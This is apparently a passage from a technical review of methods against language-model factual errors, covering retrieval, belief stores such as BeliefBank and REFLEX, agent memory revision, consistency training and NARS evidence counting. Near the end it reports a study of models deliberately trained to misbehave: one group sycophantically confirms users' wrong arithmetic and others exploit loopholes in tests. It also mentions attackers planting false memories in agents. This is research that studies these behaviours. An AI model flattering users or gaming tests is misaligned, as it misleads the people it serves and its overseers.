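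Even with both lookups, the model failed to answer 72% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly. The scores count only right answers, so they don't separate false answers from missing ones. Feldman and colleagues point out that the text memory alone put their small model above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. But the test is meant to measure what models hold in their weights, and the larger model was scored without such a memory.

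Zhao and colleagues had earlier compared triples with text search in models the size of a small GPT-2. Triples did better on biographies (23.9% against 20.1%), and text search did better on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%). This comparison is less well controlled because the text-search version probably used OpenAI's original GPT-2, which had different training data. The scores for the model with no lookup are identical to those of the original GPT-2.

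Graphs look better than plain text search on questions that need several facts. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) measured evidence recall, the share of the necessary evidence that a search finds. On simple questions from one of its two datasets, text search found 83.2%, and graph methods tended to add related but redundant material. On harder questions from the same dataset, the graph method HippoRAG found between 87.9% and 90.9%, and the paper reports a clear advantage for graphs. These figures don't measure how many final answers were right. Han (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, tested both approaches under the same protocol and also found that they have strengths on different tasks.

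Alsayyed and colleagues did measure answers, but on only 80 multi-step questions and with one 32-billion-parameter model. With access to Wikidata, the model gave 62 factual answers, up from 31 without it, according to an automatic checker. A stricter checker counted 48, up from 26. Structure may not explain all of the improvement, because the system could also read Wikipedia articles, the main source of the reference answers, and no version of it used text search alone.

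### Where lookups fail

The simplest failure is that the source doesn't contain the fact. Dolci and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the uses of a microwave oven. Without a graph, a model's answer includes reheating food, cooking simple meals and charging electronic devices. Restricting the model to an incomplete graph leaves only reheating food, which removes the false claim about charging but also the true one about cooking. They propose using several graphs and letting a language model infer the missing links, but they haven't tested this. A wrongly inferred link would also look just like a fact.

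When Feldman and colleagues' model finds no entry in its memory that is similar enough to the query, it answers from its weights. This lets it answer some questions the memory doesn't cover, but it also brings back the guessing that the memory was meant to replace.

Building the source can also introduce errors. Feldman and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 to help check 790 of their automatic annotations from 25 Wikipedia articles. The program had found 97% of the facts in the text, but only 76% of its annotations were entirely correct. Most of the others marked something that wasn't a fact, marked too much or too little text, or came with a question that didn't match. The memory copies its entries word for word from the articles, so this process can't invent a date, but it can store a fragment that makes little sense alone. It also copies any mistakes in the articles.

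Most of their finished model's errors on PopQA came from linking to the wrong entry, and fewer came from not looking anything up. Such mix-ups can easily happen when two people have similar names or two films have the same title. Making the model look something up before every answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so its decisions about when to search also caused some errors.

Finally, a model can fetch the right fact and still not use it. This was rare in Feldman and colleagues' model, which learned during pretraining to build on the values it received, but it may be more common when facts are simply added to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues observed that small models often used retrieved passages poorly and were distracted by irrelevant ones. In the Wikidata experiment, 62 of 79 answers counted as factual, but a checker found only 54 faithful to what the system had fetched. At least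 eight answers were therefore apparently right without being fully supported by the retrieved material, and the query log doesn't show where they came from.

These failures add up. Let *a* be the chance that a lookup finds the needed fact, *u* the chance that the model then uses it correctly, and *g* the chance that the model is right without it. The share of right answers is

a × u + (1 − a) × g.

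As an invented example, if a lookup finds the needed fact 90% of the time, and the system answers correctly 95% of the time when it does and 20% of the time when it doesn't, the system is right 87.5% of the time and wrong 12.5%. If it instead abstained whenever the lookup failed, it would be right 85.5% of the time, wrong 4.5%, and give no answer 10%. A question that needs two separate facts is harder, because the chance of finding both falls to 81%.

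None of these experiments shows how often a leading chatbot is wrong when it can search. The models tested have between a few hundred million and 32 billion weights, and the SimpleQA error rates for GPT-5 and its rivals in early 2026 are for answers given without search. A larger model should be better at choosing searches and reading the results, so search should greatly reduce its errors on short questions that have a clear answer on the web. The effect on long answers is harder to predict, because one answer can contain dozens of claims and the model may search for only a few of them.

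### Training a model to search

Rewards are good at changing behaviour, including when a model searches, what it searches for and which results it trusts. A developer can give a model access to a search engine, let it write its own queries and reward it for the final answer. Searches that tend to lead to right answers then become more common, even if nobody labels individual searches as good or bad. OpenAI's WebGPT was an early step in this direction. People compared answers that the model had written after browsing the web, so the preference training applied to a model that already used an outside source.

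The scoring rule for abstention can also be used to decide when to search. With a penalty of 3 for an error, a model that is 60% sure should abstain if it can't search. Suppose it can search, and each search takes 0.05 off the score because of the time it takes. If a search would raise the model's chance of being right to 90%, searching and then answering scores 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55, so it should search. If the model is already 98% sure and a search would only raise this to 99%, answering at once scores 0.92 and searching first scores 0.91. The best policy is therefore to search when confidence is low and answer from memory when it is high. This works only if the model's confidence reliably reflects its chance of being right, which training for calibration helps with.

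Search also changes what premise 4 implies. A penalty for errors encourages a model without search to decline to answer, but a model with search can look up the answer instead. The penalty is still useful when the search fails. Wei and colleagues' model, which was trained with such a penalty, declined some questions even when it had received documents. In a combined system, the documents supply facts that no reward could add, and the reward trains the model to use the documents or to decline to answer when they aren't enough.

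## Storing a model's beliefs and making them consistent

A belief store lets a program compare a model's new answers with its old ones. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) quote an exchange in which a model answered that oxygen is colorless, that it is blue, and that the gas plants produce, which it had just identified as oxygen, is green. At least two of these answers must be wrong. A program can work that out without knowing anything about oxygen if it has the rule that a gas has only one color.

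### How BeliefBank works

BeliefBank connects a language model to a growing list of the model's own answers. It asks the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether a poodle is a dog, and stores each answer as a sentence, a true-or-false label and a weight between 0 and 1 that represents the model's confidence.

A second list contains constraints, which are rules that connect sentences. For example, if X is a dog, then X has a tail, and if X is a bird, then X is not a fish. Each constraint also has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it.

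After each batch of questions, a program called a solver looks for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. Changing one of the model's answers adds a penalty equal to the model's confidence in it, and breaking a constraint adds a penalty equal to the constraint's weight. This is a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. Kassner and colleagues multiply the confidences by a constant, tuned on separate data, to balance them against the constraints.

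The program then includes three stored beliefs in the prompt for the next questions. In the better version, it picks beliefs that would conflict with one of the possible answers.

### Which belief about the swallow flips

Suppose a model has given three answers about swallows, with these invented weights:

- A swallow is a bird: true, 0.6.
- A swallow is a fish: true, 0.7.
- A swallow has feathers: true, 0.9.

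The two constraints are that a bird is not a fish (weight 1.0) and that anything with feathers is a bird (weight 0.5). The answers break the first constraint, so the solver compares the possible changes.

| Labels changed to false | Cost of changes | Cost of broken constraints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bird | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Fish | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Feathers | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
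| Bird and feathers | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The three remaining combinations each have a penalty of 1.6 or more. The solver therefore flips "a swallow is a fish", even though the model was more confident of that than of "a swallow is a bird". The belief about feathers decides the outcome through the second constraint. If that constraint had a weight below 0.1, the solver would flip "a swallow is a bird" instead, leaving the store with the beliefs that a swallow is a fish and has feathers.

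Kassner and colleagues define consistency as the share of constraints that the store satisfies, counting only those whose condition is marked true in the store. In this example, it rises from one of two constraints to both.

Adding the repaired belief to the prompt can also help the model answer later questions. In the paper's example, the model wrongly answers yes when asked only whether a swallow has gills, but correctly answers no when the prompt also states that a swallow is not a fish.

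### What BeliefBank achieved

Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 sentences about 85 animals and plants. The language model was Macaw, a question-answering model from 2021, far weaker than current ones. They measured accuracy as F1, which combines precision and recall, as the scores for long answers do. The table shows the results after all the questions had been asked.

| System | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
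|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With relevant beliefs in the prompt | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| With the solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With both | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The model accepted about 98% of the true sentences, but only about 54% of the sentences it accepted were true. It accepted false sentences such as "a poodle is a bathroom". Many of these errors conflict with several correct answers, so constraints can catch them. For example, the model accepted that a pine is both a plant and a vertebrate. Rejecting "plant" would have conflicted with its belief that a pine is a tree, among others, so the solver rejected "vertebrate".

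The test favors the solver, however. People labeled some of the sentences, and the researchers derived the other labels from the same implications and exclusions that the solver used. The implications came from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and the researchers had removed the false ones by hand. A system for general use would have less complete and less reliable constraints.

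Even with these advantages, the system sometimes replaced truths with falsehoods. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak constraints based on such traits together caused the solver to change the answer to "a rat is a cat". Stored mistakes also affected later answers. When the prompt included "a poodle is not a mammal", the model no longer answered that a poodle is a dog.

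In a brief trial, a person fixed all the false beliefs in the store, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. This raised the final accuracy and consistency by 2 points each, on top of the gain from the corrected entries.

### REFLEX and the belief graph

BeliefBank needs constraints from outside the model. REFLEX, presented in *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023), gets most of its constraints from the model itself. One example in the paper is the question of which animal gives live birth, a giraffe or a spider. When the model was tested on each animal separately, its answer was yes for both, with higher confidence for the spider.

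REFLEX turns each option into a statement and prompts the model for reasons that would together imply it, a method called backward chaining. For the giraffe, the model generated "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal"; for the spider, "rodents give live birth" and "a spider is a rodent". REFLEX then prompts the model to judge whether each reason is true and whether the reasons imply the conclusion, and records the model's confidence. It repeats the process to find reasons for the reasons, up to a fixed depth, which produces a belief graph, a network of statements and the rules that connect them.

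The graph contains three types of rule:

- **Implication:** if the reasons are true, the conclusion is true.
- **Negation:** exactly one of a statement and its opposite is true.
- **Multiple choice:** at least one option must be true, and preferably only one.

The solver must make at least one option true, but it can break the other rules for a penalty. As in BeliefBank, it chooses the set of changes with the lowest total penalty. Sometimes it rejects a doubtful rule and keeps all the beliefs. In the animal example, it rejected the claim that spiders give live birth, which left the giraffe as the answer.

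The table gives percentages for three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Test set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points, but accuracy barely changed. On net, the model answered about two more questions correctly out of 339 in the first set, five more out of 500 in the second and two fewer out of 784 in the third. These results also come from an old model with 11 billion weights. Kassner and colleagues expected the method to make larger models more consistent too, but had not tested this.

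They also examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30%, the graph lacked an important rule, and in about another 30%, the solver failed to correct a false belief. For example, the model correctly did not believe that river deltas could always provide fresh water. But it firmly held two false beliefs, that a delta is a kind of water reservoir and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct belief to match them.

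### When consistency improves accuracy

A contradiction shows that at least one belief is false, but beliefs can be consistent and still all be false. For example, a store could hold that a swallow is a fish, has gills, lives under water and is not a bird. A model's beliefs are deductively closed if they are compatible and the model accepts whatever follows from them. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (2024) calls deductive closure a necessary condition for a truthful model, but it isn't a sufficient one.

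To see when repair helps, suppose a model answers the same yes-or-no question in three wordings, always with equal confidence, and the solver flips any answer that disagrees with the other two.

| Errors in the three answers | Right before repair | Right after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each answer right 80% of the time | 80% | 89.6% |
| All three right or all three wrong | 80% | 80% |
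| Independent, each answer right 40% of the time | 40% | 35.2% |

After repair, consistency is 100% in every row, but accuracy rises only in the first. Repair therefore improves accuracy when errors are scattered among a larger number of correct beliefs and the constraints are correct. BeliefBank largely met both conditions. In REFLEX, the same model supplied the beliefs and most of the rules, so a single misconception could affect both. This may be why accuracy stayed level.

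Checking for consistency helps least with the rare, patternless facts of premise 1. A rule can exclude a birth date after the person's death, but for most people every day of the year fits equally well with the other beliefs in the store.

### Repairing claims with newer models

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents QXR, a method that doesn't use a prepared list of constraints. QXR uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims can all be true together. It checks groups because comparing claims in pairs can miss conflicts. Suppose one document states that the mill is older than the church, another that the church is older than the bridge, and a third that the bridge is older than the mill. Any two of these claims are compatible, but the three can't all be true.

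QXR searches for the smallest conflicting group by splitting the claims in two. If one half contains a conflict, it searches that half. If the claims conflict only when the halves are combined, it keeps one half as background while it removes unnecessary claims from the other, then does the reverse. Once it has found the conflicts, it deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict, and checks again.

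He and colleagues compared this with prompting the model once for the largest consistent set. The table shows some of their results. Precision is the share of retained claims that belonged in the reference set, and recall is the share of the reference set that the system retained.

| Claims and model | Single prompt, precision | Single prompt, recall | QXR, precision | QXR, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
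| VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4 | 57.4 | 98.5 | 96.8 |
| VitaminC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7 | 61.7 | 97.5 | 95.7 |
| FEVER, Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| RAMDocs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2 | 81.4 | 88.7 | 85.4 |
| RAMDocs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.5 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.2 |

With a single prompt, the models often discarded many claims that weren't part of any conflict. QXR usually kept more of them, but it was slightly worse than the single prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 on FEVER. On RAMDocs, which contains conflicting search results, QXR kept more good claims but also more bad ones.

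These scores don't measure truth. He and colleagues accept any equally small set of deletions that resolves the conflicts, so a system can get full credit for deleting the true claim in a contradictory pair. They warn against equating consistency with truth, since a repair can remove valid minority evidence. The claims came from documents rather than the model's own answers, so the experiment tests the repair step, not a complete belief store.

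*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method closer to BeliefBank. A program translates each new answer into formal logic and adds it to the earlier ones. A solver then checks whether they can all be true at once and, if they can't, identifies a group of answers that conflict.

### Memories that agents can revise

Much of the recent work on belief stores is for agents, language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. An agent may keep notes about a user for months, and many of those notes will go out of date. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents detect when new information invalidates an old note without directly contradicting it. For example, an agent might have a note that a user cycles to work when she mentions that she has broken her leg.

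*STALE* tests whether a model can recognize that the old belief no longer holds, reject a question that assumes it does, and act on the change without a reminder. The best model scored only 55.2% overall, and the paper reports a wide gap between retrieving the new information and acting on it. The notes are about a user's life, so the score doesn't measure how often models get facts about the world wrong, but it does show that storing the right information isn't enough.

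Logicians have studied such changes for decades. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey, distinguishes expansion (adding a belief), contraction (removing one) and revision (adding a belief and removing whatever conflicts with it). Revision is difficult because beliefs depend on one another. For example, if the user can't cycle, a note about when she leaves home may also be wrong. *PACMI* (2026) applies an older idea from AI, the truth maintenance system, which records the premises behind each conclusion and withdraws the conclusion when a premise fails. *PACMI* stores memories as ordinary sentences, so a language model has to infer how new evidence bears on them, and it can get this wrong.

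*Belief Memory* (2026) lets an agent store several possible explanations, each with its own probability, before deciding which is true. When a request to an online service fails, for example, the agent can record that the service may be temporarily limiting requests or may be broken. It combines evidence using the noisy-OR formula. If two observations would each make an explanation 60% likely, together they make it 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84% likely. The formula treats the observations as independent, so two copies of one report would raise the probability too much. *Belief Memory* reports gains over memories that store a single fixed conclusion, both in long conversations and in simulated physical tasks.

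*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also updates probabilities and argues that the benefit depends on how reliable the sources are. It proposes limiting updates according to their source, as a defense against attackers who plant false memories.

Consistent beliefs don't guarantee that an agent will reach its goal. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes "Belief Trapping", in which an agent keeps acting without making meaningful progress. The paper's system therefore also checks whether the same gaps persist, progress has stalled or the same beliefs keep returning.

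### Training for consistency without a store

If training could make a model's answers agree with one another, a separate store might be unnecessary. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that ordinary training scores each answer separately. They propose adding a score for related answers:

training objective = ordinary objective + λ × average consistency score

The consistency score is 0 if a set of answers is consistent and −1 if it isn't, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. A model that learned a new fact would also have to reject statements that contradict it. This is a general proposal supported by examples from earlier research, not by a new experiment.

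Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested a related method on the task of judging whether given answers are correct. Their program searches for a set of true and false labels with the highest score

U = αP − I.

P is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, I counts contradictions, and α balances the two. Without I, the program could get a high score by giving everything the same label. The rule against contradictions was that two different answers to a question can't both be true.

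They then fine-tuned the model on these labels. On TruthfulQA's questions about popular misconceptions, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights did as well as one trained on the correct labels, and the version with 8 billion did somewhat worse. A model can therefore learn to recognize many falsehoods without correct labels or a belief store.

The method relies on truth being the pattern most natural to the model. To test this limit, Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model could not have inferred this preference, and it did no better than chance.

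*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher set of tests, in which no label-free method was reliable. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, most methods picked up political leaning instead.

Consistency training can also strengthen an error. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to models deliberately trained to misbehave. One group had learned to confirm users' arithmetic even when it was wrong, for example by agreeing that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Depending on the method, consistency training reduced this sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs, and more often made it worse. It generally reduced other faults, such as exploiting loopholes in a test. Africa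 and Mani's explanation is that consistency training tends to remove unstable behaviour and reinforce stable behaviour. A falsehood that a model repeats in every context is stable in this sense.

### Who supplies the constraints, and at what cost

Handwritten constraints can be accurate, but people would have to write them for every subject. A model can write its own, but in about 10% of the REFLEX failures, the solver had accepted a bad rule. In one such rule, the premises were that some people don't mind not moving for an hour and that breathing is a kind of movement, and the conclusion was that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour.

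Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two answers agree is much easier than producing the right answer, so a language model can supply the judgments. They also acknowledge that a model could get a high consistency score by giving overly cautious answers. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never contradicts itself. They would therefore combine the score with a reward for helpful, specific answers.

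The amount of computation is another obstacle. REFLEX's graphs averaged more than 350 statements and negations per question. Comparing every pair of claims takes 435 checks for 30 claims, 4,950 for 100 and about 500 billion for a million, and still misses conflicts like the one about the mill. He et al. show that finding the best repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

In practice, many conflicts are small. If the judge makes no mistakes, the number of checks QXR needs to find a conflict of *k* claims among *N* grows in proportion to k × log N. Once someone has decided which topics are connected, a system can also repair unconnected topics separately, so a new belief about swallows needn't trigger a check of everything stored about railways.

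### Whether the model acts on the stored answer

BeliefBank and REFLEX leave the language model's weights unchanged. After REFLEX rejects the claim that spiders give live birth, it uses the repaired graph to choose its answer, but the model may still make the claim if asked directly. Kassner and colleagues therefore describe the graph as a faithful explanation of the whole system's answer, but not of the model's internal reasoning. The model's "yes" or "no" may also omit information that a probe could find inside the network.

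For multiple-choice questions this matters little, because the solver determines the final answer. In a long reply, the model writes the text, and the store can influence it only through the prompt. The results of *STALE* suggest that models often fail to act on updated information even when they have retrieved it. Kassner and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the model on the repaired beliefs, but they have not tried this.

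A program could also compare each finished reply with the store, as FLEEK does with a knowledge graph. But the program would treat the store as correct even where it was wrong. If the store contained the false belief that a rat is a cat, the program would flag a correct statement about rats as a mistake.

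## Counting the evidence for a belief

BeliefBank stores each sentence with one number, the model's confidence in it. A single number can't also represent how much evidence there is for the sentence. Suppose three of four passengers report that a ferry left on time, and 75 of 100 passengers report the same of a second ferry, so the share is 75% for both. If two more passengers from each ferry then report that it left late, the estimate should fall a lot for the first ferry and barely move for the second. A system that has stored only "75%" for each has no basis for treating them differently.

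A language model's output has the same limitation. Pretraining brings a model's probabilities closer to the relative frequencies in its training text. A model that fitted its text perfectly would give a word a 75% probability whether it followed a phrase in three of four cases or in 75 of 100. The weights may hold other traces of the difference, but the probability doesn't show it.

### Frequency and confidence

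NARS, Pei Wang's reasoning system, stores two numbers for each belief. Let w be the amount of evidence that bears on a statement, and w⁺ the part that supports it. Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, defines

frequency: f = w⁺/w

confidence: c = w/(w + k)

where k is a positive constant. Frequency is the share of supporting evidence, and confidence depends only on the amount. Wang wanted a measure that is zero without evidence, rises with each new piece and approaches 1 as the evidence grows without limit. Many formulas do this. He chose this one because it compares the evidence the system has now with what it will have after k more pieces arrive. With k = 1, a single report gives a confidence of 0.5, because the next report will double the evidence. After 999 reports the confidence is 0.999, and one more makes almost no difference.

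Confidence here measures how much evidence the system has, whereas in the discussion of calibration it meant the chance that a statement is true. If 50 of 100 passengers report that a ferry left on time, f is 0.5 and c is 0.99, so the system has a lot of evidence that the ferry is late half the time. If nobody has reported anything, c is zero. A single probability of 0.5 could describe either case.

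With k = 1, a confidence of 0.9 means that the belief is as strong as nine ideal observations would make it, though the system needn't have made exactly nine observations. NARS counts shared properties as evidence, as well as examples. For "a whale is a kind of fish", living in water is positive evidence, and the lack of gills is negative evidence. Only definitions and mathematical statements can have a confidence of 1, so observations can't revise them.

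### Adding evidence from separate sources

When two sources bear on the same statement and share no evidence, NARS's revision rule adds their amounts of evidence. The table applies this rule to the two ferries, with k = 1.

| | First ferry | Second ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of leaving on time | 3 of 4 | 75 of 100 |
| Frequency | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Frequency after two contrary reports | 3/6 = 0.50 | 75/102 = 0.74 |
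| Confidence after two contrary reports | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The system can do this without storing the counts, because it can recover them from the confidence using w = kc/(1 − c). For the first ferry, 0.80/0.20 gives the original four reports. The order of the evidence makes no difference. Confidence goes up even when new evidence disagrees with the old, because the system has more evidence overall.

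Wang gives a longer example in an early paper, written in 1993 and put online two decades later. In this paper, Wang (2013), in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, sets k at 2. A user tells NARS that doves are birds and that about 90% of doves fly, each with a confidence of 0.9. From this, NARS infers that birds fly, with a frequency of 0.9 but a confidence of only 0.288. The rule for such inductive steps is

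c = f₂c₁c₂/(f₂c₁c₂ + k) = 0.81/2.81

where c₁ and c₂ are the confidences of the two premises and f₂ is the frequency of "doves are birds", here 1. The whole species therefore counts as 0.81 of a piece of evidence. The same information about swans leaves the frequency at 0.9 and raises the confidence to 0.447. The user then adds that penguins are birds and that none of them fly. The frequency drops to 0.6 and the confidence rises to 0.548, so the exception weakens the general belief without refuting it.

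The 0.6 is an average over three kinds of bird, not the share of birds that fly. If the user had entered three species of penguin separately, the same rules would have given 0.36. Someone must therefore decide what counts as one piece of evidence before applying the formulas.

The later paper changes k from 2 to 1, which affects confidence but not frequency. With k = 2, the two ferries start with confidences of 0.67 and 0.98, and the contrary reports still move the frequencies to 0.50 and 0.74.

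### Whether this goes beyond Bayesian probability

To choose between competing statements, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation, e, which estimates how likely the statement is to hold the next time the system tests it:

e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2.

Without evidence, e is one half. As evidence accumulates, it moves towards the frequency. Substituting the definitions of f and c gives

e = [w/(w + k)] × (w⁺/w − 1/2) + 1/2 = (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k).

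Statisticians know this formula from Bayesian probability. To estimate how often a ferry leaves on time, a Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible rate before any reports arrive, and updates it with each report. If the prior is a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to k/2, the average of the updated distribution is (w⁺ + k/2)/(w + k). The prior works like k imaginary reports, half of them favourable. With k = 2, every rate is equally likely at the start, and the estimate is Laplace's rule of succession, (w⁺ + 1)/(w + 2). With k = 1, the prior is the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice.

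Confidence has a Bayesian meaning too. The expectation can also be written as

e = c × f + (1 − c) × 1/2,

so c is the weight of the data and 1 − c is the weight of the prior. Revision is the same in both systems as well. With k = 1, the first ferry's Beta parameters are 3.5 and 1.5 after four reports. Two contrary reports change them to 3.5 and 3.5, and the estimate falls from 0.70 to 0.50. NARS gives the same two expectations.

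Wang nevertheless claims that the Bayesian approach has no general way to revise beliefs. He argues that the background knowledge behind a probability distribution can include rough statistics and expert guesses, but Bayes' theorem can use new evidence only if it meets stricter conditions. The evidence must be definitely true, and it must be a statement to which the system already gives a probability above zero. Suppose the system estimates that the ferry leaves on time 75% of the time, and a second source estimates 50%. The right response depends on how much evidence supports each estimate and whether the two bodies of evidence overlap, but the number 75% includes neither piece of information. Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' theorem to uncertain evidence, accepts the new estimate but replaces the old one completely instead of weighing the two.

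The Bayesian reply is to store a distribution over all the possible rates instead of only the 75%. The distribution's parameters record the amount of evidence, as the Beta example shows. Wang discusses a related reply by the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman, who held that the standard deviation measures how far an expectation may change. Wang objects that if n tests all give the same result, the standard deviation is zero whatever n is. This is true of the test results, but the objection doesn't apply to the distribution over rates. With Laplace's prior, the standard deviation of that distribution is 0.14 after four successes in four tests and 0.01 after 100 in 100.

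Wang's answer to Judea Pearl, who developed much of the Bayesian approach in AI, is better. Pearl measures confidence by how much a belief would shift under various possible findings. Wang points out that these findings must already be among the statements the system represents, so the measure leaves out whatever the system has no concept of yet. For example, a fixed list of possibilities would omit a ferry company closing the route for a reason nobody had represented. NARS can accept a new term at any time, but a programmer can also extend a Bayesian model, and NARS cannot count evidence about something until it has a term for it.

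Wang also has a philosophical objection to the Beta estimate, which assumes a stable underlying rate. Temple University's *Evidence and Uncertainty*, a set of notes from his course, says that frequency and confidence depend only on the evidence available now, assume nothing about future evidence, and cannot be reduced to probability. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* adds that nobody can tell from a frequency alone whether it will ever settle at a limit. The objection is stronger when the evidence consists of shared properties, because it is hard to say what underlying rate a whale's likeness to a fish would estimate.

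But when NARS has to choose between statements, k acts as a Bayesian prior. Temple University's *Basic Inference* considers when a statement confirmed n times out of n should be preferred to one confirmed 19 times out of 20. By the expectation formula, n must be at least seven with k = 1 and at least ten with k = 2. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and sees no best value for it.

The starting value of one half causes a problem for rare facts. If NARS has no evidence about a person's birthday, each of the 365 possible dates gets an expectation of one half, for a total of 182.5. Wang intends the expectation for a choice between a statement and its negation, where the two values add up to 1. A Bayesian can avoid the problem by starting each date at 1/365. Wang is right that a reviser needs more than one number, but probability theory can supply the second number for simple counts, and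 it supplies a better starting point for questions with many possible answers.

### A probabilistic relative

Ben Goertzel and colleagues designed probabilistic logic networks (PLN) to resemble NARS when evidence is scarce and Bayesian statistics when it is plentiful. Each statement has a strength (an estimated probability) and a confidence. Unlike NARS, PLN also gives a probability to each term, such as the share of all birds that are pigeons.

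Suppose 80% of the birds in a park are pigeons and half of all pigeons wear rings. To estimate the share of the park's birds that wear rings, PLN also uses the shares of pigeons and ringed birds among all birds. If these are 10% and 14%, then 10% of the birds that aren't pigeons must wear rings, and the estimate for the park is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. This assumes that the park's pigeons and other birds are typical of their kinds. NARS doesn't use the general shares. Its deduction rule gives a frequency of 44% and slightly lowers the confidence.

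Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, finds that when term probabilities are very uncertain, strength times confidence in PLN is often close to frequency times confidence in NARS, even when the individual values differ. He compares formulas rather than answers to factual questions, so his analysis doesn't show which system would make fewer errors.

### A language model as the translator

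A system that counts evidence from ordinary text must first translate the text into logical notation. *NARS GPT*, begun in June 2023, uses GPT-4 for the translation and OpenNARS for Applications, a version of NARS, for the arithmetic.

After GPT-4 translates a sentence, a program compares its terms with those already in memory, using vectors that represent meaning, so it can reuse an existing term instead of creating a near-duplicate. NARS then combines the new statement with other evidence and derives conclusions. When a user asks a question, the program selects a limited number of stored beliefs by how recent they are and how closely they match the question, and writes them into GPT-4's prompt in natural language. If memory has a size limit, the program removes the items used least often and least recently, so it can lose a belief that has plenty of evidence.

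The prompt leaves out some of what NARS has calculated. *NARS GPT* negates a belief if its frequency is below 0.5, and presents the belief's confidence as its certainty. If 55 of 100 reports support a statement, GPT-4 therefore receives the statement in its positive form with a certainty of 0.99, although almost half of the evidence is against it. Anyone who read that certainty as the chance that the statement is true would be badly misled.

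The project includes programs for two tests, INT_inf and task 16 of bAbI, a collection of simple reasoning exercises from Facebook's AI researchers. Task 16 is about induction, such as guessing one swan's colour from another's. The documentation explains how to run both tests and how to compare the bAbI results with those of plain GPT-4, but it gives no scores. Hammer (2015), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) solving the Facebook AI Research bAbI tasks*, had applied NARS to all 20 bAbI tasks before GPT-4 could do the translating. The bAbI exercises supply all the facts in a short story, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that the system makes fewer false statements about the world.

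### A language model as the reasoner

A developer can also train the language model to carry out the logic itself. In *PCRLLM*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer in a fixed format that lists the premises, rule and conclusion of each step, along with their frequencies, confidences and evidence. A program can then check each step against the rules of NARS without being given the right answer.

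The problems use meaningless names such as ID_3939, so a model can't answer from memory. Each problem takes two steps and includes three useful premises and two distracting ones, all in ordinary English. A phrase such as "usually true" indicates a premise's frequency. Every premise has a confidence of 0.9, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can distinguish strong evidence from weak. It also doesn't include the revision rule, so no model had to combine two reports about the same statement.

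Li and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. For each size, they fine-tuned three copies on different rules, with 100 examples each, and tested them on 100 problems that covered all the rules. The best method took the first step from one copy and the second step from another, choosing the pair that followed the logic most closely. Larger models did better, but many settings still produced valid answers to no more than 20% of the problems, even under fairly loose standards. The larger models made more formatting mistakes, such as missing brackets, which the researchers repaired with DeepSeek-R1.

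The format makes an invented premise visible but doesn't prevent it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't trace a premise back to the sentence it came from, so a person has to decide whether to accept it. A chain of valid steps can therefore start from something the model made up. The models are also small and had very little training, so their scores are weak evidence of what a leading model could do. But there is little reason to have a language model estimate c = w/(w + k) when a few lines of code can calculate it exactly, so the division of labour in NARS-GPT seems more sensible.

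### How language models weigh evidence unaided

If language models already respond to evidence correctly, a separate system for counting it may add little. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this with 2024 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. They asked questions with different kinds of evidence in the prompt and had the models state their confidence. The table shows the percentages for SciQ, a set of science questions.

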